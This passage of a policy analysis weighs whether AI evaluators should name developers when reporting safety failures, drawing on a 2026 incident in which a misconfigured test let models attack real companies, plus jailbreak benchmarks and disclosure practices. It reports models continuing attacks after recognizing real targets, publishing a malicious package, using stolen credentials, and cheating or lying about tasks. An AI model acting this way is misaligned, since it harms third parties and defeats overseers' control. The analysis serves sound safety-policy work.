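A private audit can help the developer that commissioned it, but rivals with the same weakness learn nothing unless someone shares the findings. Whether the findings need to name the developer depends on what went wrong. A warning about the test may be enough if several companies use the same faulty one, but rivals learn much more from the name when the fault comes from how one company trained its model.

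### What a rival can use

Suppose an evaluator spreads a request for instructions to make a poison over several innocent-looking messages, and the model provides them. A rival developer would want to know what happened, under what conditions, why, and what fixed it.

| Information | What a rival can do with it | What the developer's name adds |
|---|---|---|
| What happened: the model explained how to make a poison | Try the same trick on its own model | Very little |
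| Conditions: the model version, its safeguards and the number of attempts | Repeat the test fairly | Something, if the report omits some conditions |
| Cause: the filter checked each message separately | See whether its own filter does the same | A lot, if the report doesn't explain the cause |
| Fix: the filter now reads the whole conversation | Copy the fix | Somebody to ask about side effects |

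A developer's name is most useful when the report doesn't explain what caused a flaw, because it lets a rival judge how similar its own training is. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 10% chance that an unnamed developer trains its models in much the same way. The rival's chance of having the same flaw is 30% if the training is similar and 1% if it isn't, which makes 3.9% overall. If the flaw would cost $2 million, the expected loss is $78,000, so a $100,000 check isn't worthwhile.

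If the report names a developer whose training is similar to the rival's, the expected loss rises to $600,000 and the rival should check. If it names one with very different training, the expected loss falls to $20,000 and the rival can spend its money elsewhere. A detailed description of the training would be just as useful without the name, but developers often treat such details as trade secrets, and the name reveals less about them.

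Some findings seem to depend on how a model was trained. AISI thought this was true of the cheating it measured in 2026, so a rival developer reading that study has good reason to care which company made each model.

When a report names the developer, people also know what to look for in their own records. After researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages on public wikis, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its sites for activity by OpenAI's agents. It found edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of data queries, according to Willison's *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”* (2026), a running log of such incidents.

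### A faulty test shared by four developers

Irregular, a startup in Tel Aviv, tests the hacking abilities of AI models for their developers. In 2026, its tests accidentally let models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google attack real organizations.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one of the tests, in which a model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular had invented the company's name and checked whether anyone was using it, but missed a little-known website with the same name. The test environment also had unintended internet access. Most models attacked the simulated company, but a few attacked the real website.

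Irregular found such cases in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six affected runs among the 141,006 reviewed. At that rate, a developer with 10,000 runs would have about a 65% chance of seeing no breach, if the runs were independent. A developer can therefore have the same problem as its rivals and find no sign of it in its own records, which is a strong reason for developers to share their findings.

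Anthropic's six runs made up three incidents:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the company with the matching name and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. It recognized that the system was real but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, a public library of code. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's systems.
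- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The other companies published less. OpenAI's model exploited a basic weakness in the website with the matching name, then found and used credentials there. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also exploited a weakness in an outside service. Google's Gemini guessed a password in one case and used credentials from public repositories in two others. Google said Gemini stopped each time it identified the company as real.

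### Who knew, and when

Where the companies gave dates in their own statements, the timeline below uses them. The date of Hugging Face's first post comes from Willison, and the account of when Google found out comes from The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of Anthropic's incidents takes place |
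| May | Gemini breaks into three companies |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes its first post about the attack on its systems |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models carried out that attack |
| July 23 | Anthropic starts reviewing its own tests and stops all hacking evaluations |
| July 24 | Anthropic has found all three of its incidents |
| July 27 | Anthropic tells Irregular and begins contacting the affected organizations |
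| July 29 | Irregular tells OpenAI |
| End of July | Irregular tells Google |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its account and names Irregular |
| August 4 | OpenAI publishes its account and names Irregular |
| August 5 | Meta confirms its case after a report in The Information |
| September 18 | Google confirms its cases after a report in The Wall Street Journal |

The Irish Times also connects Irregular to the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI wrote that the attack was separate from the incident in Irregular's test, and that its model got online in that test through a misconfiguration rather than by escaping.

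Meta learned of its case from Irregular, but its statement didn't give the date. Irregular told all the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Meta therefore probably knew for about a week before it spoke publicly, and Google knew for about seven weeks.

### Whether an unnamed warning would have been enough

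Anthropic wrote that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection until the July review. If so, neither could have warned anyone in April or May, with or without names, unless it had read its logs sooner.

If Irregular had noticed the first breach in April, a short warning to its customers would probably have prevented Google's breaches in May. The warning would have had to identify Irregular's test environment and the open connection, but it could have left out Anthropic's name, because Google would have had the same reason to stop testing no matter which customer's model had got out first.

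The avoidable delay in July was much shorter. Anthropic found its incidents by Friday, July 24, and told Irregular on Monday, July 27. Irregular told OpenAI on Wednesday, July 29. An immediate notice, again without Anthropic's name, could have reached OpenAI up to five days earlier. None of the companies has reported that a breach occurred during those five days, though OpenAI didn't say when its own breach took place.

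Irregular had fixed the fault by the time Anthropic published its account on July 30, and Irregular's customers had learned of it mainly through private messages. The public post mainly helped developers that used other testing firms, and Anthropic encouraged them to carry out similar reviews.

Anthropic reviewed its tests in response to a public report with a name on it, OpenAI's disclosure of July 21, and not in response to Hugging Face's post five days earlier. This may show that Anthropic took the problem more seriously once a direct competitor had admitted to it. However, OpenAI also revealed that the models had escaped from a test environment, so Anthropic knew where to look. An anonymous report with the same detail might have had the same effect.

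OpenAI's disclosure didn't prevent AISI's own incident, which happened in tests that began on July 25, four days after OpenAI's post. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, so a warning about models escaping from sealed environments may have seemed barely relevant to its tests. A rival or evaluator has to recognize its own situation in a report before it can learn from it, and naming the developer doesn't help much with that.

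### What went missing without names

Irregular's post is a good example of an anonymized public report. It explained the scenario, the mistake over the name and the difficulty of monitoring, and listed lessons for other testing firms, all without needing to identify a customer. One lesson was to recheck invented company names before every run, because somebody may have registered them since the last one.

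The Record pointed out that Irregular did not say how many incidents there had been in total. Irregular described a model that had strayed to a site with a similar name and used publicly posted credentials, but readers couldn't tell whether this case was new or one they had already heard about. They still can't be sure whether it was one of the Gemini breaches that Google confirmed in September.

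Irregular wrote that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had not yet commented. Later in the same post, it wrote only that "some of the relevant parties" had been able to finish their disclosures. A reader who trusted the first statement would have concluded that no customers were involved beyond those that had already commented.

Irregular traced the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic wrote that each of its three incidents involved a different one. Irregular may have meant only the scenario with the matching company name. Even so, another customer that relied on Irregular's account might have checked one scenario when it needed to check several. Readers could notice the discrepancy because Anthropic had named both companies.

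In this case, the testing firm's name was more useful than any developer's, because once Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had named Irregular, others could look up its customers. In August, a month before Google confirmed its breaches, ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* noted that Irregular's website also listed Google as a customer.

Google told the affected companies, but didn't think it needed to tell the public because Gemini had caused no damage and had stopped by itself. As a result, rivals couldn't learn from Gemini's success in stopping. Anthropic had just described two models that carried on and one that stopped, and had warned that three isolated incidents couldn't show whether newer models behaved better. Three more cases in which another developer's model stopped would have helped, especially if Google had explained what in Gemini's training made it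 stop. Rivals could have learned from an anonymous report that such behavior was possible, but they would have needed Google's name to know whom to ask.

Google also had a selfish reason to keep quiet. After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their cases, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that both companies pause development. Google avoided this early criticism by saying nothing, so the companies that shared their lessons first took the most blame.

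Better contracts could spread some lessons without publicity. *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, an SC Media commentary for security professionals, argues that customers should have a right to know if a testing firm later discovers a fault that affected their tests. Under such a clause, the firm would have to contact every affected customer, but it could do so without naming the others.

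Evaluators can also publish a fix without saying which model exposed the problem. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made after its own incident, including monitoring tests as they run and tightening limits on internet access. AISI wrote that it hoped the account would help others doing similar work. Other organizations can copy these controls without knowing that Mythos 5 took most of the unauthorized actions.

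### Exchanges through the Frontier Model Forum

All four developers in the Irregular case belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group through which AI companies can share lessons privately. Its other members are Amazon and Microsoft. In March 2025, the members signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information.

Under the rules in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members can share three kinds of information: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as attempts to steal a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons. Recipients may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, they can use a jailbreak shared by a rival to improve their own safeguards, but not to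 win over the rival's customers.

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a February 2026 update, reports that members have used the agreement to exchange collections of jailbreaks, details of security weaknesses and improved safety procedures. Evaluators usually leave such details out of public reports because attackers could use them. The Forum also reports that the exchanges led to improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples that outsiders could check.

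The Forum's published rules don't specify whether members learn which company supplied a piece of information. The Forum has only six members, so removing the company's name would offer little protection. The full agreement isn't public, as a commenter noted in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't see how the Forum enforces it.

It is unclear whether the Irregular fault fits the Forum's categories. An open internet connection is a weakness in a test environment, not in a model, but a model that attacks real companies might count as showing a dangerous capability. In their public accounts of July, the companies don't mention the Forum. They say Irregular told its customers directly, which was quicker than having lawyers at six companies check whether the agreement applied.

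Companies outside the Forum, including xAI and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, don't receive what members share. The Forum planned to try sharing with other leading AI companies, but in May 2026 it still described this as future work.

The Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or losing ground to competitors, so it wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reports to governments. That separation is reasonable for a jailbreak that a company found in its own model and wants others to test, but less reassuring for an incident that has already harmed somebody, because the members have a common interest in keeping it among themselves.

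The table compares the channels.

| Channel | Who can learn | Whether they know the source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report to the tested developer | That developer | Yes | Rivals learn nothing |
| Testing firm's notice to its customers | Affected customers | Only if the firm tells them | Other firms' customers may have the same problem |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six member companies | Unclear | Other developers and the public are left out |
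| Anonymized public report | Everyone | Only if they can re-identify it | Readers can't ask the developer questions or count cases reliably |
| Named public report | Everyone | Yes | The developer may redact details or resist publication |

These channels work best together. An evaluator can warn affected companies privately on the first day, share a dangerous technique with a small group, and publish the causes later. Irregular and its customers did roughly this, except that one customer's part of the account was not public until September.

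### Named ratings of safety frameworks

Developers can also learn from what their rivals do well. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a study for SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. These frameworks are policies that describe how a company plans to identify and limit catastrophic risks from its models.

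Stelling and colleagues scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%.

They also calculated that a company would score 51%, almost three times the median, if it adopted the best practice found among the twelve on each criterion. This combined score can exceed every real score because companies do well on different criteria. For example, if two criteria count equally, a company that scores 80% on the first and 0% on the second averages 40%, and one that scores 0% and 60% averages 30%. A company that copied the better practice on each would score 70%.

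An anonymized version could still report the 51%, so companies would know they could do better by copying one another, but not whom to copy. Stelling and colleagues avoid this problem by giving a score, a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each named company on each criterion, 780 entries in all. For instance, the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was 0%, and only Anthropic described a similar role. A rival that wants to create such a role can therefore check how Anthropic's framework defines it.

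Named examples also make it harder for a company to claim that a practice is unrealistic. If a competitor of about the same size has already promised to do something, the others have to explain why they can't.

Companies can learn more from one another in some areas than in others. A company that combined the best practices of all the companies would score 75% in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them, compared with a median of 20%. In risk analysis, it would score only 28%, compared with a median of 17%. A company deciding how much risk is acceptable will find few good examples among its rivals, whether or not those rivals are named.

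The ratings cover only what companies promised in writing, so a company could copy every leading practice into its framework without following any of them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring is partly subjective, and practices that each work at one company may not all work together at another.

Developers can also draw the wrong lesson from named comparisons. Several of the twelve companies judge their own risks partly by comparison with competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could let the whole industry lower its standards together. A company that sees the leader scored 34% may decide that 30% is good enough.

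The frameworks were already public, so Stelling and colleagues didn't need anyone's permission to name the companies. Leaving out the names would also have done little to hide the companies, because anyone could have identified them by searching for the quotations online.

### How aviation shares lessons without identities

Since 1975, American pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have been able to report safety problems through a system designed to hide who was involved. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), explains how it works.

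The FAA regulates aviation and can punish people who break its rules, so the reports go to NASA, which has no such power. Each report has a strip with the sender's details, which NASA stamps with the time and returns as a receipt, usually without keeping a copy. NASA then deletes anything else that could identify the sender or other people in the report.

NASA passes urgent warnings to the FAA and others as soon as it has removed identifying details, and regularly publishes what it has learned. The FAA promises not to ask for information that would reveal who was involved. According to the FAA, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

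People who send in reports get two kinds of protection. First, the FAA can't use a report, or anything it learned from one, to punish anybody. Second, if the FAA finds out about a violation in some other way, it may record the violation but won't fine the person or suspend their license, provided that four conditions hold:

- The violation was accidental.
- It didn't involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
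- The FAA hasn't found the person in violation in the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the agency that investigates them, with the identities still attached. So the system is mainly for mistakes and near misses, such as two planes passing too close to each other.

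### What AI testing lacks

NASA (2021) presented the system as a model for other fields, and AI testing resembles aviation in some ways. Irregular's faulty test was rather like a badly marked runway that several airlines use. If one pilot reports the runway, others can avoid it without knowing who reported it.

AI testing, however, has no equivalent of NASA. Irregular works for the developers, and the Frontier Model Forum is made up of them. AISI is independent of them, but it relies on their cooperation and sometimes causes incidents itself. A developer that wanted to admit a mistake confidentially would need a recipient that had no stake in the outcome and could make the lesson public while keeping the developer's identity secret.

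Evaluators also can't encourage developers to report problems by offering to waive a penalty. A pilot files a report partly because it could save their license, but METR and AISI have no power to fine developers. The European Commission could offer a similar incentive because it can impose large fines under the AI Act, but it would have to decide which violations to forgive.

Aviation reports stay anonymous partly because there are so many pilots. Many of them could have reported that a plane drifted off course at night, but only a handful of companies could be behind a report that a leading AI model published a harmful package on PyPI. To hide the developer, an AI equivalent of NASA's reporting system would have to remove details that rivals need, such as the model's reasoning for why its actions were acceptable.

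The most serious incidents in Irregular's tests might not qualify for anonymity under aviation's rules. Opus 4.7 took data from a real company, which is closer to an accident than a near miss. An AI version of the system would be more useful for cases where a model found an open connection and didn't use it. Developers also have the least reason to announce those cases.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA in October 2026, sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents. The last three are to work with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, organizations should report both incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA, and should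 tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

A voluntary document can't by itself stop a regulator or a court from using a report against the company that sent it, so a developer's lawyers may advise it to report only what the law requires. The practices still make it harder to argue that a harmless breach isn't worth reporting. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an incident is a significant, uninstructed action by an AI that breaks the operator's limits, and exploiting a weakness caused by human error can count. A near miss requires only a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an action. Gemini's three breaches in May would probably meet at least one of these definitions, even though the model stopped.

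## Delayed and partial naming

An evaluator can reduce some of the drawbacks of naming a developer by choosing when to publish the name and on what terms. It can leave names out until it knows its test is reliable, or ask developers, before they take part, to agree to be named. It can also give a developer time to fix a weakness and respond to the findings before publication.

### Anonymous trials

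MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that builds AI benchmarks, withheld names in a trial of its safety benchmark, then named systems in the full version. In *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (April 2024), Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues described the trial, in which they tested 13 openly available chat models from 11 providers and graded five of them "high risk", the worst grade. They said they anonymized the results to avoid drawing attention to any single model's strengths or weaknesses, and because the benchmark had many limitations.

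The automated grader was one of those limitations. An AI model called LlamaGuard judged all 560,170 answers and flagged 27,045 as unsafe. When people checked 660 of the flagged answers, they agreed that 358 (54%) were unsafe. They also checked 660 answers that LlamaGuard had passed and found that 88 (13%) were unsafe.

If those samples were typical, LlamaGuard wrongly flagged about 12,000 safe answers and missed about 71,000 unsafe ones. The estimate is rough because Vidgen and colleagues chose the samples to cover as many models and types of harm as possible. Still, if the results table had named the developers, the grader's mistakes could easily have harmed one company and made another look better than it should have.

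The trial didn't hide the models' identities very well, because MLCommons released the questions and the testing software. Leaving out the names mainly discouraged people from using unreliable grades to choose a model.

MLCommons launched the full version, AILuminate, in December 2024 with safety grades for the most widely used models, as AIwire (2024) reported. By then it had replaced the single grader with a group of tuned models and was keeping half of its 24,000 English questions private. According to *AILuminate* (2025), MLCommons included Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because the public was most interested in them. Companies that sponsored the work could choose whether to be included, so readers can infer little about a sponsor's safety from its absence. MLCommons published the results only on its website, where it could update them if problems arose.

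MLCommons has repeated the pattern in newer trials. It anonymized the scores in a Chinese-language trial because the test was still under development, according to its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*. In October 2025, it tested how well 39 systems resisted jailbreaks and listed them as "De-Identified System 1" to "De-Identified System 39". Of these, 35 received a lower safety grade under attack than in ordinary safety testing, according to its *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*.

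Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, cite a policy of testing only open-weight models and reporting results without naming them while a benchmark is in development. They didn't check that every model ran correctly, and they skipped any that failed, which they considered acceptable because the results were anonymous.

An anonymous trial therefore reduces the harm that an evaluator's own errors can do to a developer. The main drawback is delay. Goel and colleagues planned to release the full jailbreak benchmark in early 2026, but *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) came out that October. It reports that AI graders still tended to label safe answers as unsafe, so a version number is a poor guide to when a test is reliable enough to name models. An evaluator could instead commit to naming models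 once human reviewers agree with, say, 90% of the grader's unsafe labels, and set a date by which it will either meet that standard or abandon the test.

Some evaluators name models from the start. FAR.AI, an AI security nonprofit, named all four models in the first edition of its leaderboard in July 2026. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), reports 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Moderate grading error wouldn't erase differences that large, so FAR.AI had less need for an anonymous trial than an evaluator testing models with similar scores.

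### Terms agreed before the test

NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, has used two very different sets of naming rules. The stricter set comes from its tests of face-recognition software. Under NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), a developer accepts these terms:

- It can't take part anonymously, and NIST will publish all its results with the organization's name.
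- NIST will tell the developer its results but doesn't have to follow its recommendations.
- The developer can withdraw without a mention in the final report, but only before NIST receives its software.
- NIST can rerun tests if it later finds errors.
- The developer won't file claims against NIST over the test.
- If the developer cites its results, it must add that NIST doesn't endorse any product or company.

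The withdrawal deadline is especially useful because developers have to commit before they know their scores. In METR's Frontier Risk Report, by contrast, companies could withdraw without an announcement after METR had begun examining them. NIST's promise to publish every result also prevents developers from testing many versions and revealing only the best, as some did on Chatbot Arena.

These terms reduce an evaluator's legal risk and the chance of a dispute over whether it may name a developer. They don't help with developers that refuse to take part, and NIST won't record that a company considered entering.

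NIST has since renamed the program and split it in two, but its *Face Technology Evaluations* states that the procedures for taking part haven't changed. Many companies accept being named even when they don't rank near the top. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that the security company Iris ID placed no higher than 112th in a related test of more than 350 algorithms.

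NIST's speaker-recognition evaluations, which test whether software can identify a person by voice, protect participants much more. Under NIST's (2024) rules for that year's evaluation, its report leaves out participants' names. A team can publish its own results and identify itself in NIST's charts, but it needs written consent to identify another team or compare itself with a named rival. It also can't advertise its ranking. NIST bars teams that break the rules until they commit to following them.

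Each team must describe its system to NIST in writing and present it at a workshop. Participants can therefore learn from one another without giving the public a ranking, so a bad score does less commercial harm. But each team's anonymity depends partly on what the others do. If four of five teams identified themselves in a chart, anyone who knew the list of participants could identify the fifth. The ban on advertising makes this less likely because winners gain less by revealing themselves.

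The speaker-recognition rules would suit an exercise meant to help AI developers try out new safeguards. They would be a poor choice for testing products on sale, because customers couldn't tell which products had done badly. The face-recognition rules would give customers that information, if enough developers agreed to them.

### Notice before publication

Security researchers developed coordinated vulnerability disclosure over about three decades to keep publication from helping attackers. The usual steps are:

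1. A researcher finds a flaw and confirms it.
2. The researcher privately tells the company how to reproduce it.
3. The researcher sets a publication date, typically 30, 60 or 90 days later.
4. The company develops a fix and gives it to users.
5. The researcher publishes the flaw on that date, or earlier if everyone agrees, even if the company hasn't responded.

Telling a company privately about a flaw before publishing it gives the company a chance to fix the flaw before attackers can use it. A publication deadline is also needed, because the company could otherwise delay publication by never finishing the fix. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, cites earlier research finding that disclosure led companies to release fixes much faster.

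In 2026, researchers found flaws in three systems that let AI agents buy and sell things. They notified Google and the makers of CoralOS and Fetch.ai on July 6 and set a 90-day deadline of October 4, according to *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026). Google's reward program declined the reports, and the other two organizations hadn't responded when the researchers released the first version of their paper. That version named all three systems but withheld the exact location of the flaws and the code for exploiting them until the deadline.

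An AI evaluator could do the same, naming the developer early to warn customers and keeping the dangerous details private for longer. An attacker can rarely work out how to exploit a weakness from the developer's name alone.

Coordinated disclosure works well for AI weaknesses that a developer can fix on its own servers, such as a faulty filter, because the fix reaches everyone at once. It works less well for problems in the model itself. Cheating by OpenAI's models continued for about a year after METR reported it, so a 90-day deadline could easily have passed without a fix. A developer also can't fix copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

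Fixing one jailbreak may leave many others that still work. AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, so an evaluator that waited until no jailbreak worked might never publish. It could instead agree in advance on a measurable target, such as a minimum number of hours an expert must spend to break the safeguard.

The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. Publishing as soon as the first company fixes it puts the other companies' users at risk, but waiting for the slowest company leaves everyone else's users without a warning. The simplest solution is to notify all the companies on the same day and give them the same deadline, as the researchers did with the three commerce systems.

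A researcher who finds a flaw in ordinary software can usually publish the details once users have installed the fix. A jailbreak may remain dangerous for much longer because it could work on other models. MLCommons therefore described its attacks privately to the owners of the systems it tested in 2025, but didn't publish them or cite the papers they came from. In the 2026 version, Maple and colleagues also withheld the attack prompts and kept the evidence for authorized auditors and trusted researchers. An AI evaluator's deadline for publication should apply to the developer's name and the seriousness of the failure, but not necessarily to the method of attack.

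Delay is also harder to justify when publication wouldn't help an attacker. If a model lies to users about whether it has finished a task, keeping this secret for 90 days mostly protects the developer. A few days to check the facts would usually be enough.

### A reply without a veto

A developer with a right of reply can read the draft, point out errors and have its response published with the report. A developer with an approval right, as OpenAI had over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, can block the report's publication. The difference is clearest when the developer disagrees with the evaluator or doesn't answer.

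| What the developer does | Under a right of reply | Under an approval right |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a factual error | The evaluator checks and corrects it | The evaluator corrects it, and the developer decides whether that is enough |
| Disputes a conclusion | The evaluator publishes the conclusion and the reply | The developer can block the conclusion |
| Objects to being named | The evaluator publishes the name | The developer can block the name |
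| Doesn't answer | The evaluator publishes on the agreed date | The evaluator can't publish |

NIST's face-recognition agreement is closer to a right of reply. NIST notifies developers of their results and can rerun a test if it finds a mistake, but it doesn't have to follow their recommendations. A full right of reply would require NIST to publish a developer's objections, and the agreement doesn't commit NIST to that.

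A developer may also have the right to remove trade secrets. This doesn't amount to an approval right if the contract limits it to specific kinds of information and the evaluator can tell readers what kind of material is missing. It comes close to one if the developer alone decides what counts as secret. A third party both sides accept, such as a retired judge, could settle disputes within a few days. The evaluator should describe these terms in the report, because readers can't learn them from a label like METR's "Partnership".

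A right of reply mainly reduces the risk of publishing something false or unfair, and with it the risk of a successful lawsuit. It does little to spare a developer embarrassment over an accurate result. Early access to the draft could let the developer announce its own version first, unless it has agreed to keep the draft confidential. The evaluator should limit the length of the reply and tell readers which of the developer's claims it hasn't checked.

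### One failure, from discovery to publication

Suppose a developer called Hazel lets an evaluator test a model before release. Their contract allows the evaluator to publish results that name Hazel, including results for earlier versions of the model, when Hazel launches the model or 90 days after the evaluator finds a failure, whichever comes first. Hazel has a right of reply and can remove trade secrets, but it can't veto the report.

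The evaluator's testers then get past a safeguard and obtain useful instructions for making a biological weapon in 26 of 40 attempts.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A second tester confirms the failure |
| 1 | The evaluator privately sends Hazel the attack, the model version, the test settings and the latest publication date |
| 3 | Hazel reproduces the failure and starts work on a fix |
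| 30 | Hazel supplies a new version |
| 31–37 | The evaluator tries the original attack 40 times and new variations another 40 times |
| 38 | The evaluator sends Hazel a draft report |
| 48 | Hazel's reply is due |
| 60 | Hazel launches the model, and the evaluator publishes the named report with Hazel's reply |

The original attack now fails every time, and the new variations succeed in 2 of 40 attempts. The fix has clearly helped, but the evaluator shouldn't call the problem solved. Even with no successes in 40 independent attempts, the original attack's true success rate could be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence.

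Hazel may think it unfair to publish a failure that no customer encountered. The evaluator can lead with the results for the released version and describe the earlier failure, and how Hazel fixed it, further down. This gives Hazel a reason to fix the failure before launch, because the fix changes the results that appear first. Rivals still learn about a weakness that their own models may share, but the report leaves out the wording of the attack.

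If Hazel objects to the draft, the evaluator's response should depend on the objection. If Hazel correctly points out that the testers used a version without its final filter, the evaluator should repeat the test with the filter or state clearly that it was missing. If Hazel wants to hide how the filter works, the evaluator can remove the description but keep the failure rate. If Hazel just doesn't want its name in the report, the evaluator publishes the name anyway. Hazel could have stopped publication at this point if it had a right to approve the report, so the evaluator has to settle that question in the contract before testing begins.

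Suppose the fix fails, and the original attack still works in 15 of 40 attempts. If Hazel postpones the launch, customers aren't at risk, and the evaluator could agree to one extension, from day 90 to day 120. Repeated extensions would let Hazel block the report by never finishing the fix.

If Hazel launches the model on day 60 anyway, the evaluator should publish the name and the failure that day, because customers now need the warning. Naming Hazel could draw attackers to its model, but hiding the name gives customers little protection when weaknesses are cheap to find. FAR.AI spent about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, using publicly documented techniques. If Hazel's weakness is much harder to find and could help someone kill many people, the evaluator might be justified in waiting a few days while the government presses Hazel to withdraw the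 model.

Hazel might instead cancel the model because of the finding. There would then be no customers to warn, and naming Hazel could punish it for a responsible decision. An anonymized account of what caused the failure would give other developers most of what they need.
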